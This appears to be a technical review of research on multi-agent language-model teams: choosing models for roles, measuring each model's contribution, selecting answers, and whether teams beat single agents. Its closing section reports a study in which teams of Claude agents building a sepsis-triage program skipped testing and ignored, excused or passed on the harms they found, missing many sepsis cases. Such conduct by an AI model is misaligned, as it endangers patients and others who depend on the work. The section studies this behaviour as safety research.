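With five roles instead of two, the nine models give 9⁵ = 59,049 assignments. Testing each on 200 questions would take 11.8 million runs. At the average cost of a HotpotQA run, that comes to about $38,000, and a five-role team would probably cost more per run.

Most weak teams reveal themselves after a few questions, so a search can save money by testing them less. AgentOpt offers several methods for this. One of the best, called UCB-E, uses an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good each team might be:

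1. Run every team on a small batch of questions.
2. Calculate each team's upper bound, which is its share of correct answers so far plus √(a / n). Here n is the number of questions the team has tried, and a sets how strongly the search favours teams with few results.
3. Run the team with the highest upper bound on another batch of questions that it has not tried.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the budget runs out, then choose the team with the highest share of correct answers.

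Suppose there are three teams, the batch size is ten, a is 0.4 and the budget is 60 runs. These results are invented:

| Batch | Team tested | Correct out of 10 | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A, B and C, once each | 7, 6 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | A | 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | B | 8 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 6 | B | 7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

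Team A leads at first, but its second batch brings it down to 12 correct out of 20. The search then switches to Team B, which finishes with 21 out of 30 and wins. Team C does so badly in its first batch that the search doesn't test it again. Testing all three teams on 100 questions would have taken 300 runs.

Hua and colleagues repeated each search 50 times with different random choices. The table compares UCB-E, limited to 20% of the possible runs, with two simpler methods. Random search fully tests a random selection of teams and keeps the best. In the last column, a language model proposes the team. Scores are averages in percent, and the figures in brackets are the savings compared with testing everything:

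| Benchmark | Every team tested | UCB-E | Random search | Proposed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75 | 73.87 (62%) | 68.57 (63%) | 74.75 (48%) |
| BFCL | 70.00 | 69.90 (69%) | 67.13 (63%) | 44.03 (96%) |
| HotpotQA | 74.27 | 73.54 (76%) | 72.25 (74%) | 34.13 (96%) |
| MathQA | 98.84 | 98.37 (72%) | 98.17 (74%) | 95.82 (95%) |

UCB-E cut the cost by 62% to 76% and lost less than a point on every benchmark. It saved less than 80% because it gave more runs to promising teams, which often included expensive models.

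On the two benchmarks with two roles, though, random search did almost as well as UCB-E at about the same cost. Many teams on these benchmarks score close to the best, so a random quarter of them usually includes a good one. UCB-E has a clearer advantage on the single-agent benchmarks, where random search tries only three of the nine models and often misses the best one.

Asking a model to propose the team is cheap but unreliable. DAPLab identifies the proposer as GPT-4.1, which is older than most of the candidates and may have had little information about them in its training data. On BFCL, the average score and cost of its proposals almost match those of Claude 3 Haiku, so it probably proposed that model nearly every time. Even a proposer with good information about the candidates would have had difficulty picking a team for HotpotQA, unless that information included the fact that Opus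 would skip the solver in this harness.

Even with UCB-E, a search over five roles takes too many runs to be practical. UCB-E has to run every team at least once, and 20% of all the runs for 59,049 teams is still 2.4 million. A search of that size needs a way to predict which untested teams are worth trying. A variant of UCB-E predicts the missing scores from patterns in the known ones, but on HotpotQA its choices got worse with more data. The team it chose averaged 67.83% with a tenth of the possible runs and 61.51% with half.

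Changing one role at a time is more manageable, because only 40 other teams differ from a given five-role team in one role. In UniMASO, Cai and colleagues narrow the options further by having a language model read sample runs and move an agent's model up or down by one tier. Such searches can get stuck when an improvement needs two changes at once, so a developer should start them from several teams.

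### The best of 81 on 199 questions

Choosing the highest of 81 scores favours lucky teams. A score of 74% on 199 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the ten best HotpotQA teams are within five points of each other. Claude 3 Haiku planning for Opus scored 73.25%, about two questions behind Ministral. The scores are weak evidence that Ministral is the best planner, although the evidence that Opus planned badly in this harness is overwhelming.

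Hua and colleagues used the same questions to choose the winners and to score them, and they describe no held-out set. The search results are also limited to these questions. They show how well each method finds the team that did best on those 199 questions, which may not be the best team on other questions.

Scores can also change between versions of the same experiment. Opus scored 80.30% on GPQA Diamond in DAPLab's March post and 74.75% in the later report, a difference of 11 questions. The settings may have differed, but a developer choosing between teams a few points apart should expect such shifts.

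The page for the AgentOpt package recommends at least 100 samples for production decisions. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, which is small enough to reject Opus as the HotpotQA planner but too large to choose among the leading teams. In *Multi-Agent Question-Answer*, a tutorial for a similar tool called Cognify, the developer supplies separate training and validation sets. If the developer uses the validation questions to help choose the winner, they need a third set to measure its final score. Rerunning the five best HotpotQA teams on 200 new questions would take 1,000 runs, about 6% of the number needed to test all 81 teams.

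### Choosing a team for each question

AgentOpt looks for one assignment to use on every question, whereas a router chooses models for each question, so that easy questions can go to cheap teams. *MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router that first chooses how the agents will work together, such as in a chain or a debate, and how many to use, up to six. It then gives the agents roles from a list of 26, and finally picks a model for each agent. The training rewards correct answers and penalizes cost, as J does.

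The router chose among four inexpensive models from 2024. It averaged 85.93% on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The best router that picks a single model for each question averaged 82.42%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the four models on its own, averaged 80.54%.

Most of the gain over a single model came from programming. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, MasRouter scored 84.00%, compared with 73.40% for the best single model. On competition mathematics, it scored 75.42%, about a point above Gemini's 74.39%. Some of MasRouter's roles can use tools such as a compiler, which may explain part of the programming gain.

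Two other experiments show more clearly what the choice of models contributed. When Yue and colleagues replaced the router's choice of models with a random one and left the rest of the router unchanged, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on arithmetic and 4.3 points on competition mathematics, and costs rose by 25% and 16%. This shows that the router chooses better than chance, but a developer's alternative is usually to put one good model in every role.

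The second experiment made that comparison, using the router to choose models for two existing systems and testing each on three benchmarks. The baseline in all six cases was a team running entirely on GPT-4o-mini, the more accurate of the two single-model options. The mixed teams cost 12% to 25% less and scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher. The largest gain appears to be two more problems solved out of 129, so the lower cost is the stronger reason to use the router.

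A router can also accommodate a new model more easily than a fixed assignment can. Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to the four models without extensive retraining. It made up 27% of the router's selections on competition mathematics and 12% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 84.25% to 85.40%. By contrast, adding a tenth model to AgentOpt's HotpotQA test would create 19 new teams to consider.

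## Measuring what one model adds to a team

A team score measures a whole assignment, so a developer can't tell from it how much each model adds to the team. Developers need to know this to decide whether to drop an expensive model or add a newly released one. Researchers mainly use two measures, leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values, which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Two measures of contribution

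Let N be a set of n models, and let v(S) be the score of a team made up of the models in S. The leave-one-out contribution of model i is how far the full team's score falls without it:

v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, comes from building the team one model at a time. It is the amount that model i adds when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order:

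φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of models in S. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the models in S come before i.

Suppose models A and B each score 60 alone and C scores 40. A and B together score 62, either of them with C scores 72, and all three score 74. A team with no models scores zero. These invented scores give the following results:

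| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 2 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 2 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 60 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 60 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 32 | 2 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 26.3 | 26.3 | 21.3 |
| **Leave-one-out contribution** | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Leave-one-out ranks C first by a wide margin, while the Shapley value ranks it last. The measures disagree because A and B are good at the same questions. Leave-one-out removes A only from a team that still has B, so neither model gets credit for work that both can do. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A joins before B and adds 60 or 32 points.

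Leave-one-out is useful for a developer who wants to drop one model, since it shows that removing A or B lowers the score by only 2 points. But these contributions can't be added together, because removing both A and B would lower the score by 34 points. Shapley values add up to the full team's score, so they are better for dividing credit, but they can be a poor guide to choosing members. A developer who could afford only two models and picked the two with the highest Shapley values would get A and B, the worst of the three pairs.

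Both measures depend on which other models are in the team. If B were removed, A's leave-one-out contribution would rise from 2 to 32, even though A had not changed.

For a team of n models, leave-one-out requires n + 1 team evaluations, while exact Shapley values require a score for all 2ⁿ subsets. With eight models, that is 9 compared with 256. With the 27 candidates in X-MAS-Bench, it would be 28 compared with about 134 million.

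Rerunning a team without one agent also changes what the later agents read, which adds noise. To avoid this, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes analysing the record of a single run. A language model traces which agents' statements support the final answer, and the method divides the credit using Shapley's formula. In a medical system with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than the exhaustive calculation, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.81.

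But a single record can't show what the other agents would have done without one of them. If A states a fact that B would otherwise have supplied, A may get all the credit. Jiang and colleagues also found that some agents with low measured contributions did a lot of harm when they failed.

### Whether solo scores predict contributions

The largest test of this question comes from Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, published in October. They measured leave-one-out contributions in five pools of models:

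- four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, including ones specialized for mathematics and coding
- seven open models with roughly 8 to 30 billion parameters
- four open models with more than 100 billion parameters
- three commercial models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8
- eight academic models, each trained for a different task

The models worked together through twelve methods from three families. Routing methods send each question, or part of it, to one model. Agentic methods have the models exchange text, as in a debate. Training methods train the models, or an extra component, to work together. The twelve datasets cover general questions, reasoning, coding, science, and cultural knowledge and safety.

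Five pools and three families make 15 settings. In 12 of them, solo scores had no statistically significant relationship with contributions. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29. It was not significant in any setting that used general-purpose models or routing. Feng and colleagues conclude that standalone benchmarks are often poor guides to a model's value in a team.

They also checked leave-one-out against exact Shapley values in the Qwen2.5 pool, where four models form only 16 subsets. Over 64 combinations of model, dataset and method, the two measures had a correlation of 0.66 but a rank correlation of only 0.42. Leave-one-out was nearly always lower, because the remaining models partly made up for the missing one. The paper describes leave-one-out as tracking the Shapley value closely, which seems too strong given the rank correlation.

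The choice of measure affects the main finding. In a pool of n models, a model's Shapley value gives a weight of 1/n to the difference between its solo score and the empty team's score, which is one third for the pool of three commercial models. Leave-one-out gives this difference no weight, so the same experiment with Shapley values would probably have found a closer link to solo scores.

### Why the link may be stronger than it looks

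Each of the 15 correlations combines results from several datasets, which can hide a relationship that holds within every one of them. Here are invented results for two models on two tests:

| Test | Model | Solo score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | X | 95 | 2 |
| Easy | Y | 90 | 1 |
| Hard | X | 40 | 12 |
| Hard | Y | 30 | 8 |

X has the higher solo score and the larger contribution on both tests. Yet the rank correlation over all four rows is −0.6, because solo scores are higher on the easy test and a team has more to gain on the hard one. Calculating the correlation separately for each test would avoid this.

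The significance test may have a similar problem. According to the paper, it shuffles results within each model. Shuffling this way tests whether a model contributes more on the datasets where it scores higher, so it could easily miss a tendency for stronger models to contribute more than weaker ones.

Noise also weakens the correlations, since a contribution is the difference between two uncertain scores. If reliability means the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, then

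observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of solo scores × reliability of contributions)

GPQA Diamond has 99 test questions in this study. If removing a model changes whether the team is right on 20% of them, the estimate of that model's contribution has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the models' real contributions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of these estimates would be about 0.17. A true correlation of 0.6 between solo scores and contributions would then appear as 0.24, even if the solo scores were measured perfectly. Adding more models or datasets of the same size would make the estimate of 0.24 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.6.

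Some collaboration methods add further noise. AggLM, for example, trains a new aggregator for every subset of models, so each model's measured contribution also reflects differences between training runs.

Redundancy may explain why the link disappeared in the pools of general-purpose models. If several strong models can answer the same questions, the team can spare any one of them, so each has a contribution near zero, like A and B. Models of similar strength also have similar solo scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. These results are still useful to a developer considering adding another strong model to a strong team, but they are much weaker evidence that weak models could form an equally good team.

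### Training one member of a fixed team

A second experiment by Feng and colleagues better tests whether solo ability helps a team, because it changes one model and keeps the others fixed. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B to work with three larger models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Eight tasks and three collaboration methods gave 24 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen for answering correctly when it worked alone usually raised the team's score too. Team scores rose in 19 of 24 comparisons with GRPO and in 21 of 24 with DAPO, both standard reinforcement learning methods. GRPO raised Qwen's average solo score by 4.2 points, but the average team score by only 1.1 to 2.9 points, depending on the collaboration method.

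There were exceptions. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual multiple-choice test, DAPO raised Qwen's solo score from 75.8 to 82.0 but lowered one team's score from 85.6 to 82.0. GRPO raised the solo score by 2.6 points and lowered the same team's score by as much. These are among the worst of 48 results, each from a single run on 500 questions, so chance may explain some of the losses.

The losses were larger on 40 olympiad problems that the researchers kept out of training. The team solved eight fewer problems with the GRPO version of Qwen than with the untrained one, and ten fewer with the DAPO version. The researchers suggest that solo training led Qwen to focus on solving problems alone, even when they were too hard for it.

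Their own method, compositional reinforcement learning, rewards Qwen when the team's final answer is right. The natural reward would be Qwen's leave-one-out contribution, R − b, where R is the team's result and b is what the other models would score without Qwen. Measuring b would mean running the other models separately on every question. But this kind of training compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question, so b cancels out:

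(Rⱼ − b) − average of (R − b) = Rⱼ − average of R

The researchers can therefore train on the team's result alone. This improved the team in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points depending on the collaboration method. It also raised Qwen's solo score in 21 of the 24, by an average of 5.3 points, so solo ability and usefulness to the team mostly improved together. Rewarding the team's result was still the better way to improve the team.

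### Upgrading one role at a time

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures contributions by role, dividing an agent's work into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The researchers started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four roles, then substituted a candidate model into every possible subset of them, which takes 2⁴ = 16 configurations per candidate. The Shapley value of a role is the average benefit of upgrading it from the small model to the candidate. Every configuration can run because the small model fills any role the candidate doesn't.

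They tested nine candidates and used the Shapley values to choose a mixed team for each task:

| Task | Llama 3 8B in every role | Best candidate in every role | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.27 | 37.50 (GLM-4-Air) | 43.31 |
| Navigation planning | 58.70 | 71.90 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 74.42 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.94 | 62.85 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 67.18 |
| Mathematics | 18.00 | 86.60 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 83.80 |
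| Theorem proving | 5.45 | 85.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 86.79 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.85 | 92.63 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 92.63 |
| Operating system | 0.98 | 60.78 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 60.78 |

Replacing a weak model with a strong one throughout the system made a very large difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's individual ability is a poor guide to its value to a team. Mixing strong models made far less difference. The mixed team beat the best single candidate on four tasks, tied on two and lost on mathematics. Its largest lead, in online shopping, was about six of the 110 shopping tasks.

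The mathematics result shows the limits of choosing models by Shapley value. Four different models had the highest values: Doubao for planning, Claude for reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo for action and GPT-4o mini for reflection. Yang and colleagues tested each of these models with Llama but never with one another. Qwen2.5-32B in all four roles solved 14 more of the 500 problems than a team of these four.

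The value of upgrading the model in one role can depend heavily on which models fill the other roles. With Llama in every role, the system solved 21.6% of the algebra problems. Using Claude only as the planner lowered this to 18.4%, perhaps because Llama couldn't carry out Claude's plans. Using Claude for both planning and action raised it to 63.2%.

The roles that matter also change with the task. Upgrading to Claude raised theorem-proving scores by 79.8 points, and the action role accounted for 66.0 of them. On the operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 45.8 points of a 59.8-point gain. A developer who can afford only one strong model would benefit from first finding out which role limits the team.

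To check whether the choice of Llama mattered, the researchers repeated the robot experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model. The share of candidate pairs that kept the same order was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 50% of pairs, so the rankings for reflection are of little use with a different starting model.

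### Removing an agent or replacing its model

Removing an agent measures how much the team needs its role, while replacing the agent's model measures how much the choice of model matters in that role. An orchestrator may be indispensable even if several models could do its job equally well.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in teams of four to six agents running on GPT-5.4. In teams with an orchestrator on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, a few agents accounted for most of the importance when it was measured by removal. Importance was spread much more evenly when it was measured by replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B in one agent at a time.

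They also tested a shortcut in which a language model predicts how the team would do without a given agent. This avoids rerunning the team, but the predictions on PlanCraft were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted that the team would succeed without the agent. Using a stronger model for the predictions did not reliably help.

Leave-one-out matched the Shapley value more closely in this study than in the check by Feng and colleagues. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the type of change, and leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. The correlation was highest when the team had one essential agent, such as the only one allowed to edit code. It was lowest, at 0.10 to 0.50, on a set of office tasks where two agents had identical jobs. Leave-one-out gave most of those agents almost no credit, for the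 same reason that it undervalues A and B.

The best way to measure what a model adds is to test the change that the developer plans to make. Lu and colleagues looked for the agent whose prompt most needed improving. When they chose it by measuring the effect of removing agents, rewriting its prompt led to a success rate of 44.2%. When they instead measured the effect of rewriting each prompt, with the others unchanged, the success rate was 48.0%. By the same logic, a developer choosing a model for a role should compare the realistic candidates in that role.

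The result also depends on what the score measures. In a team of medical agents running on GPT-5-mini, researchers replaced the model with Qwen 3.5 27B in one role at a time. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 6 points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. The researchers then used these results to choose three roles in which to replace the model, which raised the ethics score by 4 points and preserved accuracy. When they removed agents instead, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

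### Different mistakes and a way to choose between answers

A weak model such as C can help a team if it is right where the others are wrong and the team can recognize this. Suppose a team already has model A and is considering a newcomer. Let u be the share of questions that only the newcomer gets right and w the share that only A gets right. Let p be the chance that the team correctly switches to the newcomer's answer in the first case, and q the chance that it wrongly switches in the second. The newcomer changes the score by

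u × p − w × q

Suppose p is 80% and q is 10%. If C is right and A is wrong on 20% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 40%, adding C gains 16 points and loses 4, which raises the score from 60 to 72. If B is right and A is wrong on only 3%, and the reverse is true on another 3%, adding B raises the score to about 62. Both results match the earlier example. B adds less than C, even though it is much more accurate, because it is rarely right when A is wrong.

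The benefit of C depends on how the team chooses between answers. A majority vote among the three models would nearly always follow A and B, so the team would miss most of the questions that only C answered correctly.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, express this as a threshold. Let M be the average quality of the team's candidate answers, O the average quality of the best candidate for each question, and s the quality of the selector. A selector that picks at random has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

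s × O + (1 − s) × M

A mixed team therefore beats repeated copies of its best model, which has average quality μ, when

s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

In the example, M is 53.3 and μ is 60. If at least one model is right on 82% of the questions, the threshold is 0.23. The team's score of 74 corresponds to a selector quality of 0.72, well above the threshold. The formula assumes that copies of the same model give equally good answers, so selecting among them does not improve the score.

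Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks. They compared each team's output with that of a single Claude Opus model. A mixed team won 81.0% of comparisons when language-model judges picked its best answer, but 49.6% when it used a majority vote and 17.9% when another model blended all the answers into one. A team of identical Opus models won 51.2% when the judges picked its best answer.

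The same judges picked the answers and scored them, so they may have favoured their own picks. With independent judges, the order of the results was nearly the same, but the win rates fell by 53% to 67%. The evidence for careful selection over blending is still fairly strong, but blending sometimes works. LLM-Blender, which ranks the answers and combines the top three, was among the more successful methods in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

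Maryanskyy and colleagues also found that adding Claude Haiku, a much weaker model, raised a mixed team's win rate and lowered its cost. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the formula explains how it could happen. Although Haiku lowers the average quality of the answers, a good selector can ignore its bad ones.

They use the threshold to explain why, in earlier work on Self-MoA, teams of one repeated model beat mixed teams on every benchmark tested. Those teams blended their answers, so weaker answers could make the result worse.

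On many tasks, copies of the same model produce attempts that differ enough to be worth choosing between. In the software repair experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, five attempts by the same model solved many more tasks between them than an average attempt did. A reliable set of tests could pick out the successful attempts without a second model. The proper comparison for a mixed team is therefore its best member, sampled several times with the same selector and budget.

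Research on debate shows how much this comparison matters. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested a variant called Heter-MAD, in which each reply comes from one of two models chosen at random. These are average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Debate method | All GPT-4o-mini | All Llama 3.1 70B | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
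| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues compare a team that mixes two models with the average of the two single-model teams and report gains of 2.7% to 8.2%. Compared with the better single-model team, the mixed team gained at most 2.4 points, and with AgentVerse it scored 1.7 points lower. The gains came mostly from questions that only one of the two models could solve, as expected if the models complement each other.

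GPT-4o-mini did as well without a debate as the best mixed team. When prompted to think step by step, it averaged 77.0 over the nine benchmarks, slightly above that team. On the seven non-programming benchmarks, taking the most common answer from repeated samples of GPT-4o-mini gave 80.4, compared with 80.0 for the best mixed team. A developer with access to GPT-4o-mini would therefore have had little reason to use a debate, even though mixing models improved most of the debates.

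Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In a study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no public link between the two models. Before building a team, developers can check for such overlap by running the candidates on the same questions and counting how often each is right when the others are wrong.

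The selector also needs to make different mistakes from the models it chooses between. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, this judge marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. The judge also marked down better models on questions it had answered wrongly. Such a selector would reject the rare correct answers that made a different model worth adding. Where possible, it is better to choose by running the code or checking the result directly, because these checks don't depend on another model's answers.

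## What the results justify about deployment

A benchmark score describes how a model performed in one test. To deploy the model, a developer has to believe several stronger claims about it, and each needs evidence beyond the score.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A scored higher than model B on these questions in this harness | Both models' results on every question, with repeated runs |
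| A is better at this function | Several separate tests of the function, with trivial baselines and varied inputs |
| A will be better in our system | A paired trial in that system, on its own tasks |
| A team is worth using | A comparison with a single agent on the same budget |
| The team is safe to deploy | Tests of the whole team for the harms in question, then monitoring |

A developer can skip some rows. For example, a developer who runs a good trial in their own system doesn't need to know whether A is better at revising in general. But strong evidence for the claim in one row is never enough to support the claims in the rows below it.

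### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. For example, a model might score well at revising code in X-MAS-Bench just by leaving good drafts alone, so a high score does not show that it revises well.

One way to check whether revising is a separate ability is to build two tests of revising, with different questions, drafts and formats, and two tests of answering. If it is, the two revising tests should rank the models more alike than a revising test and an answering test do. If they don't, the revising tests mostly measure general ability. The leading chatbots in X-MAS-Bench had nearly the same scores for revising and answering, which suggests that revising may not be a separate ability.

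A test can also cover too little of an ability. Every question in a finance test might come with all the necessary facts and have one right answer. An agent that handles insurance claims has to notice when a document is missing and ask for it, so a high score on the finance test would be weak evidence that it can do the job well.

A claim about "our system" is hard to justify from published scores alone, because a new harness can reorder the models and solo scores often poorly predict what a model adds to a team. A published ranking can suggest which models to test in the system, but it can't replace the test.

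### Whether to use a team at all

Choosing the best team is pointless if one agent would do as well. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 configurations after one model was dropped from two benchmarks. Every design had the same prompts, tools and total budget, so each agent in a team of three had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

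In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, and the agents in a decentralized team debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets workers exchange some messages. These are average success rates in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team reported | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
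| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another looks at regulatory news and a third at operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few actions in a fixed order, and the teams wasted much of their budget on it. For example, one agent looked up a recipe that any of them could have found instantly, and another checked an inventory that they could all see.

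Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the benchmarks and team designs. Without the financial analysis benchmark, the average loss would have been about 15%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks don't support that description. The threshold is expressed by the term in their equation for how single-agent performance changes the benefit of adding agents. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, that term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The term for single-agent performance itself remained significant, but it shows only that teams score higher on tasks that are easier for a single agent.

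In a direct check on software repair and command-line tasks, the 45% rule still correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases, although each configuration had only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. That seems right, because debate still helped slightly on office tasks, which are well above the threshold, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, which are below it. The rule is a good reason to try a single agent first.

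The full equation is less useful. In an earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, the equation explained 51.3% of the variation in scores not used to fit it. With six benchmarks, the figure fell to 37.3%. A simpler equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little.

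### Mixed teams and ignored experts

Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing, nearly all of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. All seven teams with an orchestrator scored below a team running entirely on the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. The six debating teams scored 2.0 points above such a team on average.

These results count against mixing models for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about choosing a model for each role, because the researchers did not pick models based on how well they performed in those roles. One comparison is also in doubt, because the paper gives two scores, 43% and 32%, for the centralized team running entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the lower score is correct, a mixed Claude team beat it by ten points.

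In all three companies' model families, the strong model helped more as a worker than as the orchestrator, by two to five points. Żywot and colleagues concluded instead that the orchestrator's capacity matters more. With about 100 tasks per team, gaps this small may be due to chance, and developers can't rely on either study to decide where to put the strongest model.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* examines teams that have no assigned roles. Four different models answer a question, discuss it for four rounds and then vote. The researchers used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Scores are percentages:

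| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The paper's main claim is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Those figures compare the team's score with the one in the last column, which counts a question as correct whenever any member answered it correctly. No single model could reach that score, so it is a poor baseline for deciding whether to use a team. Compared with the best single model, the teams were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500 and half a point to two points behind on four other benchmarks, which is too small a gap to show which is better with 100 questions.

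The team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers told it which member had the most expertise on each question. A deployed team would rarely have such precise information. Without it, the developer would pay for four models and several rounds of discussion and gain nothing over the best single model.

The same researchers gave teams a survival exercise in which they had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire. One agent had the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams' rankings had 56% more error than that agent's own, and telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help. In a similar exercise set on the Moon, teams did worse the more often the other agents proposed a compromise between the expert's view and their own. If a developer knows which agent has the relevant information, having the harness adopt that agent's answer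 is safer than relying on the others to defer to it.

### Why safe models can make an unsafe team

Companies mostly test a model's safety by having one agent talk to one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those results hold for a team whose agents all run on the same Claude model.

In their main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but a program within budget could treat only 14. The agents had to choose between the two goals because staying within budget meant missing at least half the cases.

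Either a single agent or a team of a project manager and eight coders built each program. The researchers ran each combination of model and design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

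The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, much of which was popular. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested teams only on the recommender would have thought Mythos Preview was the safest choice for the sepsis program.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or pass it on. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24.1 points. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program,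 found harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 3.9 points.

This is good evidence, with some weaknesses. The language model that identified these behaviours in the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels. Every label required a supporting quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. On the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

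Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, peer review and safety-focused reviews. In the best one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level. On the recommender, every model came within a few points of the single agent except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

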